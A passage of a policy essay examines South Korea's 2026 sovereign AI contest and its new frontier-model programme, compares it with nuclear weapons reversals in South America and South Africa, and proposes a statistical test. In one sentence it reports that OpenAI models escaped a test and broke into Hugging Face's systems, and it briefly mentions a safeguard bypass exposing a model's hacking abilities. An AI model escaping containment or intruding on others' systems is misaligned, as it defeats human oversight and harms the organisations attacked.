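In January 2026 the ministry cut two companies from the programme: Naver Cloud, part of the country's biggest internet company, and NC AI, an offshoot of a games company. Naver's model used part of a Chinese model to process images, and the ministry ruled that it was not independent enough. The ministry was criticised when it then changed its rules to admit a replacement, a startup called Motif Technologies.

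In August the ministry cut Motif, leaving LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. Motif's model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of several tests, compared with 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. Motif filed an objection (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). It said it did not want its place back, but asked to see the detailed scores and to know whether the testers could tell who had made each model.

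The evaluation gave 40 points to benchmarks, 35 to expert assessment and 25 to user ratings. Motif complained that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about 4 points in the part of the benchmark score that used the index. That part was worth 25 points, so each index point seems to have counted for a quarter of a point. Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that the best and worst teams were 4 points apart on benchmarks, 2.4 on expert assessment and 5 on user ratings. A team could therefore have led on benchmarks and still fallen behind overall. Outsiders cannot check whether this happened to Motif, because the ministry did not publish each team's scores.

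The ministry replied that it wanted models that performed well and that people would use. It said it had agreed the criteria with the participants and announced them publicly, and that Motif had done somewhat worse on usability. It also praised SK Telecom's large commercial deployments and Upstage's link with the web portal Daum. Rewarding these things is sensible in a project meant to spread the use of AI, but it favours companies that already have many customers, which a government may find harder to abandon later.

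The survivors were still well short of the leaders. The ministry said Motif's model ranked tenth in the world on the index, so the best model must have scored more than 47. That puts LG's score at less than two-thirds of the leader's, and Upstage's at less than four-fifths. The comparison is rough because the 95 percent target may not refer to this index.

### More firms with something to lose

Firms that lost in the contest went on to win other public AI projects. In September, Naver Cloud beat SK Telecom to a contract for a cybersecurity model. The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026) reports that Naver Cloud's consortium had 32 members and would get up to 256 Nvidia chips for ten months. KT and Kakao, which won none of the original five places, now each lead a team for "AI for all", a free public service. It will include chatbots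 and agents connected to government systems, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). SK Telecom leads the third team.

Most of the large Korean developers now have a state AI project to protect, including some that might otherwise have kept complaining about the contest. Still, losing an earlier project would be an odd reason to bar capable firms from these ones.

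On 2 December 2026 the National Assembly approved 9.4 trillion won (about $7 billion) for the science ministry's AI spending in 2027, roughly 85 percent more than in 2026. The next day ZDNet Korea published *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026), a report on reactions from industry and universities. The head of an AI company wanted the state to create early demand. A computer scientist wanted public bodies to buy Korean AI services instead of building their own chatbots, and to reserve chips for small firms and university laboratories. An IT trade association thought the budget offered too little to software companies. None of them asked for a smaller programme, but a reporter seeking comment from the AI industry is unlikely to find anyone who would.

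Not all of these people would oppose restraint. Like BT, a chatbot operator could carry on with existing models. New recipients raise the price of restraint only by as much as they expect to lose from an agreement.

### A second programme beside the first

In August the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, asked whether the contest's evaluation system, designed a year and a half earlier, still made sense when AI was changing every three to six months. In September there were reports that the ministry might drop the final round and set up a company to build a frontier model. An industry official told Nam that companies had already committed significant resources, so a frontier project "should be linked to the existing project by any means". This is partly a sunk-cost argument from an interested party, but it could still be right, because the teams' staff and methods might be useful in the new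 project.

On 29 September Bae wrote that the contest would continue and that South Korea must pursue frontier AI at the same time. Three days later his deputy, Ryu Je-myung, set out the plan, which Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. The state would invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), with 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 0.8 trillion for training data. It would take shares in companies instead of giving them grants, and the companies would have to add private money. The two winners of the original contest would still get 1,000 chips each throughout 2027 and could choose whether to join the frontier project.

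The final budget provides 4.6 trillion won for this work. The September draft had separate items for chips, data and talent that add up to 4.675 trillion (서, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*), so the two figures probably differ only in rounding. The ministry asked for this money a month before Ryu presented the plan, and in October it still had not decided who would build the model or how to choose them. It had asked parliament to pay for a programme that did not yet have a design, though budget deadlines may explain the order.

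In an interview in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026), Ryu was fairly open about why the first project would go on. He said the two winners had expected certain benefits and had trusted the policy, so the ministry was considering how much of an incentive to give them in the new programme, though he did not want this to distort how it allocated resources. Keeping such promises has value, since companies that had seen the government abandon one contest before the final would be slower to enter another. Continuing the project also spares ministers from announcing that it has failed, and either motive could have led to the same decision.

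### Officials from competing firms

Two senior officials responsible for AI policy came from firms in the contest. Bae ran LG AI Research until President Lee Jae-myung picked him as science minister in June 2025, the month the project began. That same month, Lee made Ha Jung-woo, who had led AI research at Naver Cloud, his senior secretary for AI.

LG survived the August cut with the lowest index score of the four, although the ministry said LG's model had done well on reliability and risk management. Naver was eliminated in the first round. There is no public evidence that either man influenced the scores.

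In the domestic-politics model, an adviser's sincere enthusiasm can make restraint harder, even without favours to a former employer. Bae told parliament on 6 October that he had proposed the frontier programme himself, according to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*. He had discussed it with the president's office and finance officials, but some of the minutes were incomplete. Appointing a minister with his background was reasonable, since few people understand frontier AI without having worked for a developer. But it also meant that the government's most senior AI adviser had come from the industry the government was funding.

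The ministry also asked the companies in the contest whether it should give them all more chips or concentrate its resources. They answered that competing at the frontier would take something like the frontier project. LG had already made a similar argument in August, when one of the heads of LG AI Research said that the company could not match the world's leaders without a much larger model (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*). He described its slower progress that round as a necessary stage. He may well be right, but his argument turned a disappointing result into a reason to spend more.

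One decision went against the insiders. Bae told parliament on 23 October that the ministry had first considered giving the frontier work to the contest's two winners. *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* (서, 2026) reports that the ministry decided against this because giving more than 10,000 chips to companies that had been getting about 1,000 could look like favouritism. It chose to hold an open competition and to invest in shares instead of giving grants. If the finalists had controlled the policy, they would presumably have kept their automatic claim to the work.

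### The case that the facts changed

Bae and Ryu explain the new programme by saying that frontier AI became more important. In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. Ryu said the government and Korean companies agreed that competition had entered a different phase. Bae told parliament that a frontier project was needed to respond to cyber threats and solve problems people had not been able to solve. If they are right, the programme's true value rose, and an impartial government would also have demanded more in return for restraint.

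There is good evidence for the cyber threat. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that, over eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company's network to completing more than half of it.

Some people outside the programme also favoured a change. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, who suggested that concentrating on frontier AI could be more effective. He doubted that the original contest was still needed, because companies and public bodies would prefer a frontier model once they had one. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University warned against paying twice for the same datasets and wanted the government to state its aim. The independent lawmaker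 Han Dong-hoon objected that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the project began, and that what South Korea had lacked was a strategy. Han has a point. The ministry should have expected those advances to continue, so only progress it could not have foreseen is a reason to change the plan.

The cyber argument also fits the programme's target poorly. Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies, and hoped for a model nearly as good as China's best open ones. In July 2026, British and American government testers tested one of those, Kimi K3, on 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks. Anyone can also download the Chinese models, so a Korean equivalent would be most valuable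 where officials did not trust a Chinese model, or if China stopped releasing new ones.

The minister's explanation fits the new frontier project better than it fits the decision to keep the old programme. If coalition pressure and embarrassment explain only that decision, they will keep about 2,000 chips from other uses next year, compared with the 10,000 newer chips for the frontier project. But the companies' advice also affected the size of the frontier project, and nobody outside the ministry can say by how much.

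### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the American Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners working in the United States. The department reportedly acted because a way around the safeguards had exposed the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, and on 1 July international users got Fable back with tighter safeguards.

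Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses that had built the models into their work and had to stop mid-task. The government had published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. French president Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. The episode gave supporters of sovereign AI an example of the cut-off they had been warning about. But some were already campaigning. Cosine had announced its British model four days before the Commerce Department's letter.

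The withdrawal may have played only a small part in South Korea's decision. In October Bae and Ryu mostly cited the arrival of Mythos in April and the threat of cyberattacks. An opposition lawmaker, Park Jeong-ha, asked about a draft budget that the ministry had reportedly sent to finance officials on 29 May, two weeks before the withdrawal. Bae said lawmakers could inspect the draft but finance officials objected to handing it over. If the draft included the frontier programme, the withdrawal cannot have been the original reason for the programme, although it may have helped the programme survive.

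How much more a national programme was worth after June depends on how long a cut-off lasts and how much of the lost service a domestic model could replace. Suppose that losing the American models costs a country $50 million a day. An interruption of 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July, then costs $950 million. Suppose also that the government used to think there was a 2 percent chance of this each year and now thinks there is a 20 percent chance. Its expected loss over ten years rises by about $1.7 billion. A domestic model that could do 40 percent of the work would be worth about $0.7 billion more than before. An adviser who assumed that each cut-off would last a year would arrive at a figure about nineteen times as high. (The figures are invented and ignore discounting.)

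The withdrawal also made foreign promises less valuable. Half of a $10 billion benefit package, for example, might be access to American models. If the government's confidence in that access falls from 95 to 70 percent, the package loses $1.25 billion in expected value, which in this example is more than the programme gained. Sponsors would have to add money or offer benefits that are harder to take back, such as models that run on the country's own computers.

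Building a frontier model would not end the dependence either. More than four-fifths of South Korea's planned investment is for chips from an American company, and the United States controls exports of those too. Installed chips keep working, however, so a country that lost its supplier would have years to adjust instead of hours. Woodward and Rogoyski think that all but a handful of states are unable to train models at the leaders' pace, because the cost of doing so at least doubles each year and two countries hold about 90 percent of the computing power. They recommend negotiated guarantees of access, running models on domestic hardware, open models as a backup, and shared regional projects. The withdrawal justified spending on several of these, and some would be compatible with a restraint agreement.

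A country may still build its own system when cheaper protection exists. Europe built the Galileo satellites despite decades of alliance with the United States, because the Americans could cut off its access to GPS in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski think the problem is worse for AI, since private firms with their own shareholders control the models.

Other shocks could help the case for restraint. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. One government might conclude from this that frontier AI is too dangerous to build, while another might conclude that it needs a frontier model for defence. A programme coalition has people ready to argue for the second conclusion.

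### When to make an offer

The obvious time to make an offer is before the government commits its money. South Korea's frontier programme has a budget but no recipients yet. The ministry planned to invite bids once the budget had passed, choose the winners around February 2027 and start in March. Anyone making an offer in January would be dealing with companies that hoped to win. By the summer, they might be dealing with a new company that had 10,000 chips and private shareholders. Park put the total investment at 16 trillion won (about $12 billion), including 11 trillion from private investors, who would also expect compensation if the programme stopped.

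Early offers also have drawbacks. Sponsors might pay a government to give up a programme that it would soon have dropped anyway. If they paid every country that announced one, they would encourage more announcements. Insiders' forecasts are untested at the start, so a government may believe in a programme more firmly than it will after a missed target.

The price can therefore fall for a while in the middle of a programme. For about six weeks, from late August to the beginning of October 2026, South Korea's ministry was openly questioning its existing project and parliament had not yet voted on the new one. A foreign offer might have let ministers end the existing project as their side of a bargain, which is easier to defend than ending it because it had failed. States need far longer than six weeks to negotiate a treaty, so to use such a period, the sponsors would need to have already published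 an offer with terms that a government could accept when its doubts were greatest.

The sponsors could also announce that the offer would shrink as a country's programme grew, to discourage waiting. The threat would be hard to believe, because a larger programme would worry the sponsors more and they would be tempted to raise the offer instead of cutting it.

### Pressure or a sound change of mind

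The draft budget of 29 May would be useful evidence because it predates some of the events now used to justify the frontier programme. If it included the programme and a reasoned estimate of its benefits after Mythos, that would support Bae's account. If papers from before April already included the programme, the ministry probably wanted it for other reasons and found the cyber argument later. Complete minutes would also show whether anyone without a stake in the programme had questioned its cost.

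A government that changes its mind for good reasons should usually be willing to stop some of what it was doing. South Korea's ministry narrowed its old project's purpose to supplying industry with cheaper and more specialised models, but kept the money and the contest. The February evaluation could test whether the new purpose is real. If companies and public agencies choose the winning models over foreign ones when they have to pay for them, the project has a use that does not depend on its supporters. Adoption would be weaker evidence of this if the ministry had to require or subsidise it.

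Private investment might be the best test, because companies that invest their own money in the frontier programme without a state guarantee probably expect it to succeed. Park worried that the government would lean on companies to contribute, which would make their contributions much less informative. It would help to know whether any foreign or financial investors joined, since they depend less on the ministry's goodwill, but in October Ryu had not yet decided whether to let foreigners invest.

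The ministry could also say in advance what result would make it end the programme. Ryu said the ministry was asking experts what target would persuade the public that the money had been well spent. If it set the target before paying out the money and had an outside body measure the result, a company would find it harder to present a poor result as a reason for a larger budget. The first project had a numerical target, but when the teams fell behind, the ministry changed the purpose of the contest and started another programme.

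## Outside threats or domestic interests: evidence from nuclear reversals

Benefits aimed at laboratories and firms work best on a government that wants its programme mainly to please them, which means a high *λ* in the earlier model. A government that mainly fears a foreign cut-off has a high *V̂* and a *λ* near zero, so it asks for about the same amount whoever receives the money.

Several governments began pursuing nuclear weapons and later stopped, and historians can check what changed beforehand. Evidence that a foreign threat faded first supports the security model, while evidence that the programme's supporters lost power first supports the domestic-politics model.

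### Exporters, banks and the bomb

Solingen (1994) argued in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* that a government's nuclear policy tends to follow its economic strategy. Leaders who open their economies rely on exporters, large banks, central bankers and skilled workers, all of whom want access to foreign markets, loans and technology. From the 1970s, a state that kept its nuclear intentions ambiguous risked losing some of that access, first because of American laws and then because supplier countries restricted nuclear trade. This gave companies that imported advanced computers a reason to care about nuclear policy, even if they had never thought about it before.

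These leaders also have a domestic reason to close a big nuclear programme, because it supports the state enterprises and ministries they are trying to shrink, and closing it weakens their opponents. Solingen argues that such governments see little value in the bomb to begin with, and so rejects the idea that they simply sell it for money. They would have a low reservation price, and might even welcome an excuse from other states to stop.

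The opposing coalition includes firms that compete with imports, state employees, unskilled workers and politicians who use state companies for patronage. Armed forces sometimes join because economic reform threatens their budgets, and nationalist or radical religious movements join in some regions. These groups find self-reliance attractive in itself, and they can use foreign pressure to give up a programme as an argument for keeping it.

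Solingen limits the theory to undecided second-tier states, excluding the first five nuclear powers. The theory is meant to explain what the security model leaves out. South Korea, Taiwan and Israel faced much the same dangers for thirty years, yet some of them changed their nuclear policies. Egypt, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa changed course without a superpower's promise of protection. Democracy doesn't explain the pattern either, since military rulers in Argentina and Brazil began cooperating in 1980, while elected governments in India and Pakistan failed to agree on disarmament.

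Some of Solingen's evidence depends on timing. Egypt, for example, began opening its economy in 1974 and that year joined Iran in proposing a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. This is suggestive, but Sagan criticised the same kind of argument in the security model. A country whose policy changed direction several times would be better evidence.

### Argentina and Brazil

Brazil's nuclear policy did change from one president to the next. Getúlio Vargas, a nationalist, wanted an independent nuclear capability in the early 1950s, and the admiral in charge of research tried to buy three uranium centrifuges from West Germany. João Café Filho, who succeeded Vargas in 1954, wanted foreign investment. He dismissed the admiral and gave the United States a two-year monopoly on Brazilian uranium research and extraction. The next president, Juscelino Kubitschek, relied on Vargas's old supporters.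 He had parliament investigate American influence on nuclear policy, and the investigators recommended an independent programme.

Juan Perón announced that Argentina had mastered nuclear fusion, relying on a false claim by the Austrian physicist who ran the programme. After the army overthrew Perón in 1955, the navy took over the nuclear programme and protected it from successive governments. In 1976 a new economics minister, José Martínez de Hoz, challenged its cost as part of an attack on bloated state industry, but Solingen reports that the navy fought him off. The programme could evidently withstand a determined economics minister while it had a sponsor in the armed forces, which were then running the country.

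The decisive turn came after Carlos Menem in Argentina and Fernando Collor in Brazil won elections promising to end very high inflation. In November 1990 they renounced nuclear weapons, and by December 1991 they had agreed to mutual inspections. Collor closed apparent weapons test sites. Menem put Argentina's programme under a planning director who wanted to privatise it. Collor resigned in 1992 and his successor courted nationalists and the military, but Brazil's foreign and economics ministries still pushed nuclear safeguards through the lower house.

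Argentina and Brazil had not fought each other since 1828, yet both were expanding their nuclear programmes in the 1970s. The simplest security explanation, that neither threatened the other, therefore cannot explain why they later stopped. Sagan adds that Argentina lost the Falklands War in 1982 to Britain, a nuclear power. On the security model, that defeat should have made an Argentine bomb more attractive.

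A better version of the security argument is at least based on a change, namely Argentina's decline. Argentina nearly went to war with Chile in 1978, lost a war to Britain in 1982 and saw its economy shrink. It could no longer keep up with Brazil, so it had reason to constrain Brazil through an agreement.

In *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, Spektor (2015) checked these explanations against declassified papers and interviews. The two countries were suspicious of each other, but neither seems to have feared the other country getting a bomb enough to set off a race. Many of their scientists had trained together in Europe or the United States and exchanged information informally. Argentina kept cooperating even though it knew about a secret Brazilian test site whose existence Brazil's government was still denying.

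Brazil's army, navy and air force disagreed over the nuclear programme, and each had its own laboratory because they were competing for scarce money. The navy, which won that competition, wanted reactors for submarines and argued against a weapon. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016) quotes Maximiano da Fonseca, the navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." The navy still strongly supported enriching uranium. The coalition behind the programme wanted the technology and the budget, but its most powerful member did not want a bomb.

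Solingen's account also has a timing problem. Argentina and Brazil began cooperating in 1979 and 1980, when generals ruled both countries, about a decade before the reformers of 1990. Solingen replies that bankers, exporters and technocrats already had considerable influence over those military governments. But Spektor found that the generals cooperated largely to protect their programmes from American pressure. In 1977 President Carter persuaded West Germany to withhold technology from Brazil, and Argentina was in a similar dispute. The two countries were harder to isolate if they resisted together. Middle powers that pool their AI efforts might likewise be trying to preserve national programmes, so sponsors should not take cooperation as a sign that a country is ready for restraint.

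Finance became more important by the 1980s, when finance ministries and some companies in both countries thought the nuclear programmes were scaring off foreign investors. Elected presidents wanted to save money but could not simply close the programmes, and for several years they only opened them to each other.

The absence of a serious threat helps explain why neither country built a bomb, but not why they spent so much for so long on the means to build one, or why they gave up the option when they did. The shift in power from the programmes' supporters to economic reformers explains both better.

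### South Africa

South Africa got much further. It built six bombs, then dismantled them, and remains the only country to have given up nuclear weapons it made itself.

South Africa's nuclear industry began in the gold mines. FFI (2008), a report from Norway's defence research institute, describes a company founded in 1951 to extract uranium from the by-products of gold mining. Sixteen mines were in operation by 1955. According to Horton (1999), in *Out of (South) Africa*, the United States bought about 40,000 tons of uranium oxide for some $450 million and trained more than ninety South African scientists and technicians. These purchases and training helped create the nuclear establishment that American diplomats later tried to restrain.

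South Africa's first work on nuclear explosives was also for mining. Barletta and Ellington (1999), in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, trace it to a 1969 committee on their use in mining. In 1971 the minister of mines secretly approved research on a device, and in May 1974 scientists tested a scale model without nuclear material. Sagan cites South African scientists who said that the mining and nuclear industries had championed the work, partly to improve their standing abroad. F. W. de Klerk, the president who ended the programme, later explained it as a response to Soviet expansion, especially after Cuban troops intervened in Angola. But that intervention came in October 1975, more than four years after the minister approved the research.

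This is good evidence about the research, but accounts differ on when South Africa decided to build weapons. An American intelligence report dated the decision to 1973, de Klerk to 1974, and Waldo Stumpf, who headed the Atomic Energy Corporation, to 1977. Officials at Armscor, the state arms company, dated it to October 1978. The early dates place the decision before Cuban troops arrived in Angola, while the later ones place it after that and after a Soviet satellite had found the test site and foreign pressure had forced South Africa to abandon its first test. Stumpf had some interest in the later date, since it made the atomic agency's early work look peaceful.

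The strategy for using the weapons came late too. From 1978, the plan was to say nothing unless South African territory came under threat, then tell the United States or another power privately, and finally demonstrate a bomb publicly. Horton interprets this as an attempt to make the West come to South Africa's defence. Sagan thinks officials were finding a use for devices they already had. Nobody had consulted the armed forces about the design, and the first device was too big for an aircraft to deliver.

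In September 1985, during the war in Angola, President P. W. Botha capped South Africa's arsenal at seven bombs and stopped work on plutonium devices. Scientists continued to study more advanced designs, but Horton notes that Armscor gave these little priority until they offered a way to prolong the programme. If insiders had controlled policy, they would probably have got more than this. A government acting purely on fear might also have hesitated to set a limit during a war.

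De Klerk took office in September 1989 and told his advisers that South Africa would have to give up both apartheid and its nuclear weapons to end its isolation. The foreign threat had already eased, because an agreement in December 1988 provided for Cuban troops to leave Angola and for Namibia to become independent. Sagan points out that de Klerk acted before the Berlin Wall fell, and that officials dismantled the bombs and burned the records before telling the world. This suggests they feared leaving the weapons to a government led by the African National Congress, which would be a domestic motive but one unrelated to the mining or nuclear industries.

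Liberman (2001) drew on dozens of interviews with policymakers for *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* and found partial support for explanations based on security, the nuclear establishment's influence, and economic incentives. The timing of the main decisions fits the security model, but the remote threat and confused strategy fit it poorly. Secrecy gave the nuclear establishment more influence, yet politicians made the decisions both to arm and to disarm. The record is also consistent with economic incentives. Liberman concluded that the South African case cannot settle the dispute, because the theories make weak and overlapping predictions about it.

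Even South Africa's method of dismantling its bombs has two explanations. In July 1990 de Klerk chose to take them apart one at a time instead of immediately disabling half of each. This kept a deterrent until the last bomb was gone. The project's independent auditor, a retired nuclear physicist, also thought a slower pace would help the staff accept the decision.

By then, secrecy had probably weakened the insiders' position. About 400 people worked on the weapons at the programme's height, and voters did not know the weapons existed. Once the president turned against the programme, it had few outside supporters to defend it. An AI company with paying customers, investors and a record of open letters would be much harder to close quietly.

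### What the statistics add

Statistical studies compare many countries, including those that never wanted the bomb. Singh and Way (2004) divided the path to nuclear weapons into three stages: exploring the option, pursuing it seriously and acquiring a weapon. They used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a country will reach a stage in a given year if it has not already reached it. They also used multinomial logit, which estimates the chance that a country is at one stage rather than another.

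The study found that countries were more likely to proliferate if they were more economically developed, faced external threats, lacked a great power's protection or had few links to the world economy. Development probably reflects the ability to build nuclear weapons more than the desire for them. The findings on threats and protection support the security model, while the finding on economic links is what Solingen would expect.

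Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007), in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, used data from 1939 to 1992 to study separately which states had nuclear weapons programmes and which had the weapons themselves. Security concerns and technological capacity helped to explain which states had programmes, while security, economic capacity and domestic politics helped to explain which had weapons. Members of the NPT were less likely to start a programme. But the study measured domestic politics by how democratic a country was and how much unrest it had, not by the influence of its nuclear laboratories.

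Debs and Monteiro offer the most developed security theory, in which a state wants the bomb only if it faces a serious threat that its own forces and allies do not deal with. It also needs an opportunity, because its enemies may attack before the bomb is ready. A strong state can deter such an attack, but a weaker one needs a powerful ally to protect it in the meantime. Weak states without allies may therefore want nuclear weapons most and still not get them. In an appendix to *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Monteiro and Debs rate each case on the level of threat, the state's power relative to its adversaries and its protection by allies, and conclude that the states that got the bomb fit the theory.

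The theory has a practical consequence for benefit packages. An ally can stop a weak state by threatening to withdraw protection, but it has to offer a stronger one better protection. By analogy, a supplier of AI chips might be able to threaten a country with no alternatives, while a country with its own chip industry would have to be given reliable access. (Nobody can end an AI programme with an air strike as easily as a reactor project, so the part of the theory about opportunity applies less well.)

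Later work has made these results look less secure. *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (Alexander Montgomery and Sagan, 2009) warned that the studies relied on uncertain dates and on variables that poorly matched the theories. *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (Mark Bell, 2016) tested whether the usual variables stayed significant when combined in different ways, and whether they could predict cases not used to fit the models. Few of the variables did well. Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks (2014) did find a stronger domestic effect when they compared types of dictatorship instead of looking at democracy in general. Dictators who ruled without a party or army able to restrain them were more likely to pursue the bomb.

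Part of the difficulty is the small number of cases. Only nine states had built nuclear weapons by 2000, so each is a ninth of the evidence on acquisition, even in a study with thousands of yearly observations. South Africa's decision alone has four possible dates.

### Measuring a coalition

No data set measures the strength of each country's nuclear lobby, so researchers use substitutes. A common one for Solingen's theory is trade as a share of national income. Big economies trade a smaller share because they can buy more at home, so the United States and India appear inward-looking whatever their policies. Sanctions can also reduce a country's trade after it starts a weapons programme, and low trade would then appear to have caused the programme.

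Counting firms or staff does not show how hard a programme is to stop. Solingen's *Macropolitical consensus and lateral autonomy in industrial policy* found that Argentina relied on its own private firms to build its nuclear industry, while Brazil used state enterprises and foreign equipment at the expense of its private firms. Yet parts of Brazil's military kept a secret programme going in the late 1980s, although a count of private suppliers would have suggested that Argentina's programme was harder to stop. South Africa had few bomb makers, but they got further than either country.

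Judging a coalition's strength by whether its programme survived would make the theory impossible to refute. A fair measure has to use facts known before the decision, such as who sat on the committee, who controlled the budget or how many legislators had a plant in their district.

The security model has a similar problem. Solingen notes that experts disagree widely about how vulnerable particular countries were. Researchers who rate past threats must rely on histories of each case, and some of those histories rest on the leaders' statements that Sagan distrusted.

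The choice of cases can also mislead. Countries that gave up nuclear programmes are by definition those where the programmes' supporters lost. The strongest coalitions are in countries that never stopped, so studying only reversals may make coalitions look weaker than they are. Studying only countries with programmes has the opposite bias, because it misses inward-looking governments that never wanted the bomb. Mexico, for example, protected its industries heavily in the 1960s but led the campaign for a Latin American treaty against nuclear weapons. Chile, Colombia, Peru and Venezuela do not fit Solingen's theory neatly either.

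The nuclear evidence does not measure each motive's exact share, but it suggests that insiders have most influence over whether research starts, how long it lasts and how much it costs, and that threats matter more when leaders decide whether to build a weapon. A sovereign AI programme is arguably closer to the research stage, since it produces useful technology without depending on a single decision. That would make the domestic coalition more important in AI than it was for the bomb.

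### Who might oppose an AI programme

The groups that restrained nuclear programmes have so far been much less hostile to sovereign AI. Banks are central to Solingen's restraining coalition, yet HSBC, Lloyds and NatWest are helping to design Cosine's British model. Airbus, one of Europe's largest exporters, signed the letter supporting EuroStack. A country could lose access to foreign loans and technology over a nuclear programme, but a national AI programme carries no such penalty today and often attracts foreign investment.

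A restraint agreement that cut off chips and threatened sanctions, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would, could give exporters and banks in countries that refused to sign a reason to care about frontier AI policy, just as the importer of computers had a reason to care about nuclear policy in the 1970s. The penalties would then create some of the domestic opposition to AI programmes that the agreement's sponsors need.

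Recent evidence suggests that trade pressure can work in technology policy. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks over a Canadian tax on digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax within days. In December 2025 the American trade representative named SAP, Siemens and Mistral among the European companies that might face fees or restrictions if the EU did not change its treatment of American technology firms. Such threats also help companies that want to sell domestic AI, because they can point to the threats as proof that the United States is an unreliable supplier.

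Firms that want the best available software might resist a rule that forced them to use a weaker national model. In July 2025 the chief executives of SAP and Siemens told a German newspaper that restrictions on data were holding back European AI more than a lack of computing capacity was. Both companies work closely with American cloud providers. In September SAP announced a service for the German public sector that would run OpenAI's models on Microsoft technology. Two months later it also announced a partnership with Mistral, so it may just want to sell whatever its customers ask for.

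Not all large users want to stay with American suppliers. Cigref is a member-funded association of big French companies and public bodies that buy digital services. A study it commissioned, published in April 2025, estimated that Europe spends about €265 billion a year on American cloud services and software. Cigref used the figure to argue for European alternatives. Its members would benefit from more competition among their suppliers but would lose if the government made them buy European.

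Finance ministries have the most direct reason to object, and Britain's has acted on it. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, saying the previous government had promised them without setting aside the money. The largest was an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, where the university had already spent £31 million on a building for it. The new government found it easier to stop a project it could blame on its predecessor, as Sagan's account of nuclear reversals would predict. But in June 2025 the Treasury agreed to provide up to £750 million for the same machine. The delay saved little, and the project survived much as Argentina's nuclear programme had survived Martínez de Hoz.

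Public auditors can raise similar doubts without having a budget to defend. They can embarrass a programme's supporters, but they cannot end the programme. The European Court of Auditors, which the EU funds, concluded in April 2025 that Europe was very unlikely to reach its target of a fifth of the world chip market by 2030. The Commission itself forecast 11.7 percent.

Communities near data centres have been the most active opponents. Data Center Watch counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. It belongs to 10a Labs, an AI security company, and developers who want to avoid such opposition are likely customers for its research. In December 2025 more than 230 environmental groups sent Congress a letter asking for a national moratorium on new data centres. Food & Water Watch, which organised the letter, is an environmental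 campaign group funded by donations and foundation grants.

These campaigners object to electricity bills, water use and noise. Most do not mind whether a data centre runs a national model or a foreign one. They could slow a country's frontier programme, but they would also resist a benefit package that paid for domestic data centres to run foreign models. Sponsors who saw them as allies might therefore face their opposition once the agreement was signed.

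Few governments have scaled back a national model. Singapore probably comes closest. In 2023 its state-backed researchers released small language models for South-East Asia that they had trained from scratch. They later switched to adapting foreign open models, first from Meta and Google and then, in November 2025, from Alibaba. Cost is enough to explain the switch, although Solingen's theory would also predict a relaxed attitude to foreign technology in a country whose trade is worth about three times its national income. Adapting a good foreign model is far cheaper than training one and gives a small country a better result. Singapore also kept funding the work, so its researchers lost little.

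### A test for AI programmes

Researchers could test the two explanations by checking whether the size of a country's programme tracks its exposure to a foreign cut-off or the size of its domestic AI industry. Countries where the two explanations predict different programme sizes would be the most informative.

| Country | If fear of a cut-off drives spending | If domestic industry drives spending |
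|---|---|---|
| High exposure, small AI industry | Large programme | Small programme |
| Low exposure, large AI industry | Small programme | Large programme |

A simple statistical version would be

*P* = *a* + *bE* + *cI* + *dY*

where *P* is public spending on domestic AI models and computing as a share of national income, *E* is exposure to a cut-off, *I* is the size of the domestic AI industry and *Y* is income per person. The letters *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are numbers that the analysis would estimate. A large *b* would support the security explanation, and a large *c* the domestic one.

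The analysis would have to include both *E* and *I*, because a country with a big AI industry can supply more of its own needs and is therefore less exposed. Leaving one out would distort the estimate for the other. Researchers should also measure the industry before the programme began. Public money creates firms, so measuring it later would partly count the programme's effects as its causes.

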